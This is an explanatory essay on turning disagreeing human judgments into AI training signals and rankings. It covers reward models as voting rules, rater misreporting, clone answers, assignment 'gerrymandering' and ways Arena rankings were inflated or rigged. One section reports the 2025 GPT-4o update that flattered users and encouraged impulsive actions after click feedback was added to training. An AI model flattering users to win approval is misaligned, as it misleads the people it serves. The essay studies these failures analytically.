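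Surprisingly, groups in which everyone wrote similar amounts were less likely to settle their dispute, and less likely to be right when they did. Perhaps one person often knew the rule and the others only had to accept the explanation. Or easy cases may have needed just one short explanation, while hard ones led everyone to write more. Either way, word counts are a poor way to detect whether a dominant speaker pressured the others to agree.

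Discussions, like open votes, could set off cascades, in which chance early remarks decide the outcome. If they did, the same people should often judge similar cases differently when they met again. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) brought the same jurors back together under new pseudonyms, so they didn't know they had already worked together. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, juries were more consistent than individuals, but only when they deliberated. This is some evidence against cascades, though a jury would also be consistent if the same forceful member got their way every time.

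When annotators reach agreement through discussion, it is hard to tell whether they have corrected mistakes or conformed to one another. For *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two experienced ones and found stigma in 67% of the texts, while the other two found it in 30% and 25%. The team resolved its disagreements through several rounds of discussion and then revised the guidelines. We can't tell from the agreed labels whether the newcomer had misunderstood the task or had noticed stigma that the others had grown used to.

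One of Wikibench's participants worried that "small guys" would follow "big guys" because everyone could see who had given each label. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* reduced this risk with pseudonyms and private final choices. *Collab* (2026), a study of people who label deepfake videos together, acknowledges some conformity and suggests showing people their peers' labels only after they have submitted their own. Peers could still influence any revisions, so a project should keep both the first label and the revised one.

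Wikibench keeps each editor's label alongside the primary one, but editors can change their labels after a discussion, so the final counts may understate how much they disagreed at first. The comparison of ORES and Revert-Risk used only the primary labels, so minority views stayed in the dataset but did not affect either tool's score.

### Three records of an unresolved case

Experts often disagree about the answers that developers most need to get right. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated chatbots' answers on mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement, and was lowest on the answers most critical to safety.

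Suppose ten psychiatrists discuss a chatbot's reply to someone in distress, and then six call it unsafe and four call it safe. The developer could record the single label "unsafe", the 60–40 distribution, or each label with a written reason.

The first two lead training to penalise a model's predictions differently. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label, averaged over the labels.

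| Predicted chance of "unsafe" | Penalty if the record is "unsafe" | Penalty if the record is 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

A model trained on a single label does best by being certain, while one trained on the distribution does best by predicting 60%, so it can learn that the case divides experts. A developer could then have the chatbot answer such cases more cautiously or pass them to a person.

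Adding raters doesn't make the single label more informative. If 60% of psychiatrists would call replies of this kind unsafe, panels of five would label them unsafe by majority vote 68% of the time, and panels of 101 about 98% of the time. A model trained on the larger panels' labels would learn that hardly anyone disagrees.

A distribution can also mislead when it comes from too few raters. Panels of five would put the majority on the wrong side in 32% of these cases, and Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* warns that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few to capture real disagreement. The distribution also depends on who the raters are. *Threading the Needle* (2025) compared four datasets of judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, and found that different groups of annotators could produce very different distributions.

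Recording who gave each label helps with this. *Jury Learning* (2022) trained a model to predict each annotator's judgment of whether a comment was toxic, then let content moderators choose the make-up of a simulated jury. Their choices changed 14% of the outcomes. The method makes the choice of judges visible, but someone still has to choose them.

Neither a single label nor a distribution of labels shows why people disagreed. The four psychiatrists who said "safe" may have overlooked a sentence, which would be a mistake to correct, or they may believe that a blunter warning would have driven the person away, which would be a professional view to keep.

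Written reasons can separate labeling errors from legitimate alternatives. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) uses a dataset in which four annotators gave a one-sentence reason for every label on about 500 items, then judged whether each reason, including their own, supported its label. A label is probably an error if nobody accepts the reason for it, while a minority label is probably a legitimate alternative if other annotators accept its reason.

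Annotators' reasons also show differences that their labels don't. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), the same annotators judged statements first against a text and then against a picture. On items where the pattern of disagreement changed, annotators kept their label 391 times, but in 157 of those cases they changed their reason. A distribution of labels would not show those 157 changes.

A model trained on reasons can learn what a judgment depends on. It might learn that psychiatrists object to a reply that omits a crisis line, unless the person has already called one. People can also turn reasons into instructions. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) tested a procedure in which a group discusses a disputed case and writes a guideline for similar cases instead of producing a label. This saves later raters from repeating the argument, but if six people write the guideline over the objections of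 four, the minority view disappears from every case the guideline covers.

The reasons annotators give may be unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* draws on decades of research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no real opinion, or form a preference on the spot. An annotator who has to justify a label may notice that they have no view, or may invent one and defend it.

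Since giving reasons and discussing them takes time, developers will probably reserve these steps for selected cases. They could select cases by having several AI models label everything first. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders and found that they tended to disagree about the same texts. Sending those texts to people would concentrate effort on ambiguous cases, much like sending close cases to Taobao's veterans. But if all the models shared a bias, they would agree, and no person would review the case.

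## Reward models trained on conflicting preferences

Most feedback on chatbots consists of comparisons with no discussion or written reasons. Fitting a reward model to these comparisons amounts to using a voting rule, so that rule determines whose preferences prevail when raters disagree.

### From comparisons to Borda scores

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, by minimising the sum of a penalty, log(1 + e^−(w−l)), over all comparisons, where w is the winning answer's score and l is the loser's. The penalty is close to zero when the winner scores far above the loser, and it grows as the loser's score rises relative to the winner's.

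When training has minimized the total penalty, every answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. If an answer won more often than its score predicted, raising the score would reduce the penalty further. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the answers with the highest actual win rates get the highest scores. An answer's average win rate is its Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work on ranking players in tournaments.

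The result holds under ideal conditions, where the developer knows how the whole population would split on every pair of answers and can give each answer whatever score fits best. A real reward model learns from a small sample of comparisons and has to compute its scores from the text.

In this example, 100 raters compare three answers, A, B and C, to the same question. Sixty raters prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40 prefer B to C and C to A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

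| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but B gets the highest score. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. These scores predict that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. One score per answer can't reproduce all three pairwise results, and B's unanimous win over C outweighs its narrower loss to A. If a language model starts equally likely to give each answer, training with β at 10 makes it give B about 95% of the time.

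Many developers reduce the judgments on each pair of answers to a majority label before training, so a 60–40 split counts the same as a unanimous vote. Halpern and colleagues explain that the reward model's scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. If answer A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, A comes first.

### Compromise and strength of preference

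Every rater ranks B first or second, whereas 40 rank A last. The Borda rule tends to favour compromises like B. That can be useful in a chatbot that serves people with different views, but critics object that the rule rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

Whether B is the better result depends on how strongly people feel. If the 60 would rate A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0 out of ten, and the 40 would rate them at 0, 10 and 5, average satisfaction is 9.4 with B and 6.0 with A. If the 60 would instead rate them at 10, 1 and 0, and the 40 at 8, 10 and 9, then A averages 9.2 and B only 4.6. Raters who always pick the answer they prefer would make the same choices in both cases, so a developer couldn't tell the cases apart even with unlimited comparisons.

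Collecting slightly more information from each rater would help. Halpern and colleagues cite research showing that, under certain assumptions about the form of people's preferences, two comparisons per rater, but not one, are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population. The time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strong the preference is.

### Raters who misreport their preferences

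If more than 20 of A's 60 supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's score falls below 0.6 and A wins. The other 40 raters can't counter this by lying too, because they already rank B first and A last.

In practice, a rater who sees only B and C may not know that A exists, but a coalition can skew the results without knowing. If its members want a chatbot to take their side on immigration, they can mark down every moderate answer, even when the alternative is worse. The coalition can also be smaller than a fifth of all raters, because if only ten people compare B with C, three liars are enough to change the result for that pair.

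Misreporting can also backfire on the raters who do it. Imagine that 45 raters prefer A to B to C, 45 prefer B to A to C, and ten put C first and split evenly between A and B for second. Honest answers give A and B scores of 0.7 each and C a score of 0.1. If the two large groups each rank the other's favorite last, A and B drop to 0.475 and C wins with 0.55, even though 90 of the 100 raters like it least.

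In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examined whether training methods can be strategyproof, meaning that no rater can expect to gain by misreporting their preferences. They proved that two recent methods for learning from diverse raters are not, and that with one of them a single dishonest rater can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the rater disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

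Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that complete protection can greatly reduce raters' satisfaction. In the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, or 1% with 100 raters. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can pass over an option that nearly everyone wants.

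How much raters gain by lying also depends on how the developer uses the scores. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) analysed a system that picks between two options with the probabilities its fitted scores predict. They proved that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof in this setting if raters always choose the option they prefer, the system later faces the same mix of questions, and people's satisfaction is a weighted sum of features that the system can represent.

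If such a system were given the three pairs in the 100-rater example equally often, it would choose A 40% of the time, B 47% and C 13%. If 21 of A's supporters lied, A would stay at 40%, B would fall to 40% and C would rise to 20%. Lying would only make the system choose their last choice, C, more often and their second choice, B, less often. A chatbot is more vulnerable, because it isn't restricted to two options and training can push it strongly towards whichever answer scores highest.

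### Near-duplicate answers

Including C determines whether A or B wins, even though nobody ranks C first. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. The result therefore depends on which answers are in the pool, and reworded copies of an answer change the pool too. The table assumes that raters split evenly between an answer and its copies.

| Pool of answers | A's score | B's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
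| A, B and C | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| A and B only | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| A, B, C and three copies of A | 0.54 | 0.52 | A |
| A, B, C and three copies of B | 0.60 | 0.58 | A |

Even adding copies of B makes B lose, because its lead comes from its unanimous win over C, and the copies reduce that comparison's share of the average.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding an answer almost identical to an existing one can substantially change the scores that standard reward learning produces. This could easily happen by accident, because language models often produce one answer in many wordings. Someone who supplies the answers could also do it on purpose, without any rater having to lie. In a small experiment, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, since superseded, to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of rater, who differed in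 how much they valued food, art and romance. The reward model scored romance highest with the original descriptions, but art highest after the researchers added near-duplicates.

Their remedy weights each answer by how distinctive it is. The method represents answers as points in a space, with similar answers close together, and sets each answer's weight to the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer. In one of the paper's illustrations, an answer has a weight of 0.375, and adding a near-copy raises the total for the two to only 0.42. In the Paris experiment, the weighting kept the scores roughly stable.

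The developer still has to choose how to measure similarity. Software may classify two answers that recommend 5 mg and 50 mg of a drug as near-duplicates, although the difference in dose could kill someone. Procaccia and colleagues also make no claim about how often near-duplicates distort real datasets, and they can't determine this from simulated raters.

### When a reward model reverses a unanimous preference

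If each answer's score can be set independently, an answer that all raters prefer to another always scores higher. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so an answer may not score higher than another even when all raters prefer it.

Suppose a reward model scores answers by length and accuracy, and learns from a single rater who cares a lot about accuracy and a little about length. The rater likes the first of three answers best, and it is much longer than the other two. The second and third are nearly identical, but the rater prefers the third because it is very slightly more accurate, despite being very slightly shorter. Two of the three comparisons involve the first answer and mainly reflect length. If the weights on the two features have a fixed total size, the best fit therefore puts nearly all of it on length. The model then ranks the second answer above the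 third, even though the rater prefers the third.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use a version of this example to explain how the failure arises. With several raters, disagreement can limit the weights even when their total isn't fixed, because large score gaps increase the loss when some raters hold the opposite view. Hollender and Kraiczy also treat written principles as voters, and a reward model could then score an answer higher than another that is both more helpful and less toxic.

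The same paper proves that reversals remain possible with more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with suitably bounded parameters. Better data can help a model that adds up weighted features. Under some further assumptions, such a model respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the differences are equally large, though it can still contradict a consistent majority ranking. These results are mathematical constructions, so they don't show how often such failures occur in a large reward model trained on millions of comparisons.

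### Raters without settled preferences

Voting theory usually takes voters' preferences as given. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for evidence that raters have stable preferences at all. They used two datasets in which people had scored the same or similar items more than once on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored the harm of two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in their technical wording.

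When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 cases in which one person's scores for identical text differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to people having no real opinion and 14 to people forming a preference on the spot. For example, one rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These classifications are judgment calls, and they cover only cases that were already inconsistent.

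Removing inconsistent raters from the harm dataset reversed the majority's view on 18.6% of prompts. It also made the data stricter, because the less consistent half of raters judged content about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Random noise should have pushed ratings up about as often as down, so the inconsistent raters were not just adding noise.

One possible explanation is that less careful raters overlook harm. Part of the link could also come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency would then partly select for strict raters. The paper leaves open whether filtering produces better reward models. It suggests that developers repeat a small subset of questions to check how stable their raters' answers are.

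In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone switches their choice. Fifty online participants compared pairs of chatbot answers and then explained each choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants didn't object to 91% of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

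The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were meaningless. Participants couldn't see the two answers side by side when they wrote their explanations, so they had to remember unfamiliar text. Some participants who reported nothing wrong still wrote explanations that matched the answer they had originally chosen. In ordinary data collection nobody switches the choice, so the original label would be kept. The experiment is stronger evidence against relying on written reasons, because people can evidently produce them for choices they never made.

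Wu also reversed some labels to measure how errors affect reward models. Reversing 10% at random reduced a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that developers could easily miss. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. For the smaller of two models, it halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and for the larger, when about 33% were. Errors in close cases did the most damage. Reversing the 30% of labels with the narrowest score gaps nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Contested questions are likely to produce many close cases.

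### Steering a model through honest raters

Even honest raters with stable preferences can produce a skewed model if somebody controls who judges what. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives an example in which Alice is stricter than Bob about health answers, and Bob is stricter than Alice about political ones. Alice is initially assigned a political answer and Bob a health answer. If the organiser swaps their tasks, both answers become more likely to be labelled "unsafe". Each person still judges one answer, and each answer still has one judge, so an audit that only counts participation would not detect the swap.

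The researchers name the practice after electoral gerrymandering, in which politicians redraw districts to favour their party. They tested it on existing datasets in which the same people had judged many items. A program first used each person's past judgments to predict how that person would rate new items. It then assigned people to items to collect as many "unsafe" judgments as possible. The program couldn't change how many items each person judged, how many people judged each item, or the required demographic mix of each item's judges. The researchers looked up those people's real judgments only after fixing the assignments, and then trained a model on them.

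Because workloads were fixed, the program gained nothing from people who were strict about everything. It could use only differences that depended on the subject, like those between Alice and Bob.

Four tests used people's judgments of whether chatbot conversations were safe. The table compares the steered models with the average of models trained on six assignments that ignored past judgments. The last two columns are in percentage points.

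| Test | Raters | Judgments used | Change in share flagged unsafe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller dataset, first split | 104 | 312 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| Smaller dataset, second split | 104 | 312 | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| Larger dataset, fewer judgments | 144 | 432 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| Larger dataset, more judgments | 144 | 1,296 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The first result is very large, but it comes from one way of dividing 350 conversations into training and test items, and another division gave a much smaller effect. The models flagged a conversation whenever its score passed a fixed threshold, so a modest shift in scores could change whether many conversations were flagged if most scores were just below the threshold. That may explain part of the difference.

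The last result could be due to chance. In an earlier comparison with only two neutral assignments, the steered model in that test flagged 5.5 points fewer conversations than the neutral ones, but that could also be chance. The study shows that steering can have a very large effect but doesn't establish that it usually does.

A further test used 48 people's ratings of hazards in road videos. Assignments designed to raise the model's ratings increased them by 3.6 points out of 100, and those designed to lower them reduced them by 3.5. The two models differed by 7.0 points. This difference almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled which videos each person's past ratings belonged to, so the steering depends on knowing who is strict about which content.

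As a partial remedy, the researchers fixed half the assignments by a rule that ignored past judgments and let the program choose the rest. The difference between the two models fell from 7.0 points to 2.8, and from 9.0 to 3.5 with a second type of model. This required no extra work, but the researchers tested it only on the road videos. They also tried limiting how many items of each kind a person could judge, which reduced steering on the videos but had no clear benefit on the chatbot conversations.

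Fully random assignment, as on Taobao, would prevent the organiser from skewing the results by choosing who judges what. A developer can't always randomise fully, because some prompts need doctors or Arabic speakers, but it could hide raters' past judgments from whoever assigns the work. Assignment could also skew the results unintentionally, for example if a manager keeps sending medical prompts to the raters who have been strictest about medical advice.

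### Remedies from social choice theory

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, offers several alternatives to standard reward learning. Each protects something different, as the 100-rater example shows. They all start from the recorded judgments, so none can correct for unstable preferences or steered assignments.

| Method | Result in the example | What it protects | What it gives up |
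|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward learning, strongly optimised | B nearly always | Answers that most people find acceptable | The majority's preference for A over B |
| Majority label for each pair | A | Answers that beat every rival | The size of each majority |
| Nash learning | A | Answers that beat every rival, and a mixture if none does | The minority's view whenever one answer beats all others |
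| Random rater | A 60% of the time, B 40% | Honest reporting and a share for minorities | The intense preferences of a few people |
| Median of raters' weights | Depends on the answers' features | Resistance to exaggeration | Some information about how strongly people feel |
| Minimum satisfaction for each person | Depends on how strongly people feel | Those who would lose most | Some average satisfaction |

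Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people would prefer, on average, to those of any competing model, rather than to maximize a single score. In the simplest case, this produces a maximal lottery, a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats. Mixing matters when majority preferences form a cycle. If a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Any single winner would be arbitrary, so the lottery gives each answer a third of the time.

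Maximal lotteries also have a theoretical advantage over standard reward learning. In a model by Halpern and colleagues, η measures how reliably raters pick the answer they like better. When η is large, the best possible average satisfaction is at most about η/2 times what a maximal lottery achieves, and no other method using the same anonymous comparisons can guarantee a smaller ratio. For standard reward learning without a penalty for drift, the ratio can reach at least about η, and possibly something closer to η². Exact copies of an answer don't affect a maximal lottery, though near-copies can.

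Raters have no incentive to lie when the developer follows the preferences of one rater chosen at random, a rule economists call random dictatorship. A false report matters only if the liar is chosen, and then it gets the liar a worse result than an honest one would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a developer doesn't need a separate model for each rater, because one model with suitably random responses can give each rater the same average satisfaction as random dictatorship, or come as close to that as the developer likes. In their setting, voting separately on each question also removes the incentive to lie.

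Random dictatorship ignores how strongly people prefer an answer. If 99 people slightly prefer an answer that would seriously harm the hundredth person, it gives that answer 99% of the time. In theory, the loss has no upper limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in real data on four subjects, including kidney allocation and chatbot answers, because the data contained no such extreme conflicts.

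Kleine Buening and colleagues' median method estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, then takes the middle value for each feature. If five raters put weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on brevity, the mean and the median are both 3. If the last rater claims 100 instead, the mean jumps to 22 but the median stays at 3. The method also allows for uncertainty in each estimate, so it is only approximately strategyproof. Its guarantees require enough varied comparisons from every rater and a model that can adjust each feature independently. The second condition is hard to meet when, for example, a shorter answer has to leave out a warning.

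Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of satisfaction protects people directly. In data from 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that standard RLHF, random dictatorship and even the policy with the highest average satisfaction all left some people worse off than random choices would have. Setting a minimum prevented this but lowered the average, mostly because of a few people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's. The method requires data on how strongly people feel, which probably gives them a reason to exaggerate.

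Bridging would protect agreement across groups instead of individual minimums. With all these methods, the designer must still choose what to protect, and the theory is unfinished. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists 18 open problems, including some on incentives for honesty and resistance to manipulation.

A developer can also train several reward models that together reproduce the observed split, rather than forcing everyone into one ranking. It can then show users more than one answer, vary the answer between conversations or let people choose a version. In the example, 60 people could get A and 40 could get B. This suits questions of taste and many questions of value, but it is less suitable when one person's answer affects somebody else, such as a request for help harassing a neighbour. Halpern and colleagues warn that personal versions may reinforce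 what users already believe.

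## Open votes on chatbots

A developer that hires raters chooses them and decides how many comparisons each makes, whereas in open feedback people decide for themselves whether to take part and how many comparisons to make. The best-known open system is a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later changed its name to LMArena and, in 2026, to Arena.

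Visitors to Arena type any prompt and see answers from two unnamed models side by side. They vote for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad", and then see the models' names. Arena fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, with one score per model instead of one per answer, and ranks the models by score. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes that pick a winner between them, and a model with a 10-point lead only about 51%.

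Visitors have cast more than 82 million votes, according to Arena (2026). AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards* reports that the project's 2024 research paper found good agreement between visitors' votes and experts' ratings.

### Publishing the best of many scores

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million Arena comparisons. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model under disguised names and published a score for only the version they preferred. They counted 27 such versions that Meta tested in the month before it released Llama 4, ten that Google tested between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

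This practice inflates a ranking even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is estimated from a limited number of votes, so luck pushes it above or below the model's real strength. Suppose every version has a real strength of 1,200 points and luck typically shifts a score by 10 points (one standard deviation). The best of 27 scores will then average about 1,220, so the company would usually outrank a rival that submitted one better model with a real strength of 1,210.

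In practice, versions differ in quality. The last two columns of the table assume that their real strengths also have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Versions tested | Best score if all are equally good | Best score if they differ | Real strength of the version with that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 | 1,208 | 1,204 |
| 10 | 1,215 | 1,222 | 1,211 |
| 27 | 1,220 | 1,228 | 1,214 |

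When the versions differ, half of the gain is real, because testing helped the company find a better one. The other half is luck.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of a small model without telling the operators. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

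Companies that take part also get data, because they can record the prompts that visitors send to their models. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received about 30%. They also trained a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of test questions drawn from the site, but brought little benefit on other tasks. A company with more data could therefore learn to please Arena's voters without making its model much better in general.

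### The operators' reply and later rules

Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for. It said large companies submitted more because they built more. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Arena noted that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. The absence of academic laboratories from private testing fits either account, since they may not have known about it or may have had nothing to test.

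The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. In the study's simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

The arithmetic behind the table implies that scores must have a standard deviation of about 5 points to produce a gain of 11 points from 50 tests. Luck alone could plausibly produce that spread after 3,000 votes. A gain of 50 points from 20 tests requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is plausible only if each version had few votes or the versions differed a lot in quality. If they differed a lot in quality, much of the gain would be real.

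Arena also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so they gave no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but it supports the study's argument, because a company that published the higher score would gain four places by luck.

Arena rejected a claim that open models received 8.8% of the data and gave 40.9% instead. The study's 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena's objection to the training experiment was stronger, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters.

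Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Companies get private results and can withdraw an unreleased model |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Companies can test several, if the site has capacity |
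| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | Arena gives reasons for retiring models but sets no such quota |
| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena adopted the last recommendation but not the first two, which would have done most to prevent selective publication. Since September 2025, it has instead marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. New votes reduce the inflation but may not remove it. For example, if the earlier votes still count, 2,000 new votes would reduce an 11-point bonus based on 3,000 votes to about 7 points.

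### How few votes can move a ranking

Scores near the top can be so close that a few votes decide the order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two votes (0.003% of the total) from Arena's historical data changed which model came first. In both votes, a leading model had lost to a much weaker one. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that such upsets are rare, so each one has an unusually large effect on the scores.

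Nobody had cheated in this case, and the two leading models were practically tied. Arena now publishes each model's rank alongside the best and worst ranks it could have, given the margins of error.

Two other studies simulated deliberate manipulation to avoid affecting the live ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that roughly a thousand coordinated votes could change the order of leading models. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, used about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of new ones could raise a model's rank. In both studies, the attacker had to work out which model wrote each answer, so hiding the names gives only weak protection if models have recognisable styles.

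The first of these studies involved Arena's developers, who already used bot protection, rate limits on voting and software to detect malicious users. They were also adding logins and a test to distinguish people from bots. Arena knew of no real attempts to manipulate the ranking, although some may have gone undetected.

LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes further filters. In July 2025, the site began discarding most votes on heavily repeated prompts, which removed about 10% of all votes. It also strengthened a filter for conversations in which users tried to find out a model's identity; such conversations accounted for less than 4% of votes. In September, it started removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. This filter is meant to exclude people who vote arbitrarily, but it could also exclude sincere voters with rare tastes.

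Prizes can attract bad votes even when no voter is trying to change the ranking. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes an open arena for models that write Basque, where about 1,680 people cast 12,890 votes in two weeks. The prizes increased participation but also attracted dishonest users who voted as often as possible without caring about quality.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

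Chatbot companies also collect open feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in their products. OpenAI used these clicks to help train an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model at the time, and began releasing the update on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

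According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept flattery in check.

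A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the signal from users' clicks gives them 6 and 9. If the clicks have 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores 7.6 and the flattering one 6.6. If they have 50%, the flattering answer wins 7.5 to 7.0. Above 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

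Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. The results were good, but if users reward flattery during training, they will probably also reward it in a test based on the same kind of reaction. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

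OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the clicks contributed. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and says that changes to user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and the freshness of its data each "may have" played a part. It says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, but it doesn't report how much weight the new signal had or any results from training the same model without it, which would be the most direct test.

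In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction could reveal advice that people come to regret, such as encouragement to quit a job in anger. But it takes longer, and people who stop using the chatbot may never report their regret.

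### Who gives feedback

Rating an answer is optional, so the users who do it may not be typical. Suppose 1,000 people receive a flattering answer that pleases 400 of them and makes the other 600 uneasy. If 10% of the pleased users click thumbs-up and 2% of the uneasy ones click thumbs-down, the company receives 40 positive clicks and 12 negative ones. The answer then appears to have 77% approval, although it pleased only 40% of the people who received it. OpenAI's longer account gives no figures on who clicks or how often.

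Arena has found a related difference between visitors who come to compare models and those who come to use one. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of ordinary single-model chats into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these comparisons had longer and harder prompts and involved more coding. The earlier ranking was based on visitors who had chosen to compare models, so it gave such tasks less weight than they have in ordinary use of the site.

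The new votes introduced two biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if the earlier answers in the chat came from a model made by the same company. Arena estimates both effects and removes them from the scores. Users can also skip the vote, in which case Arena has no preference to count.

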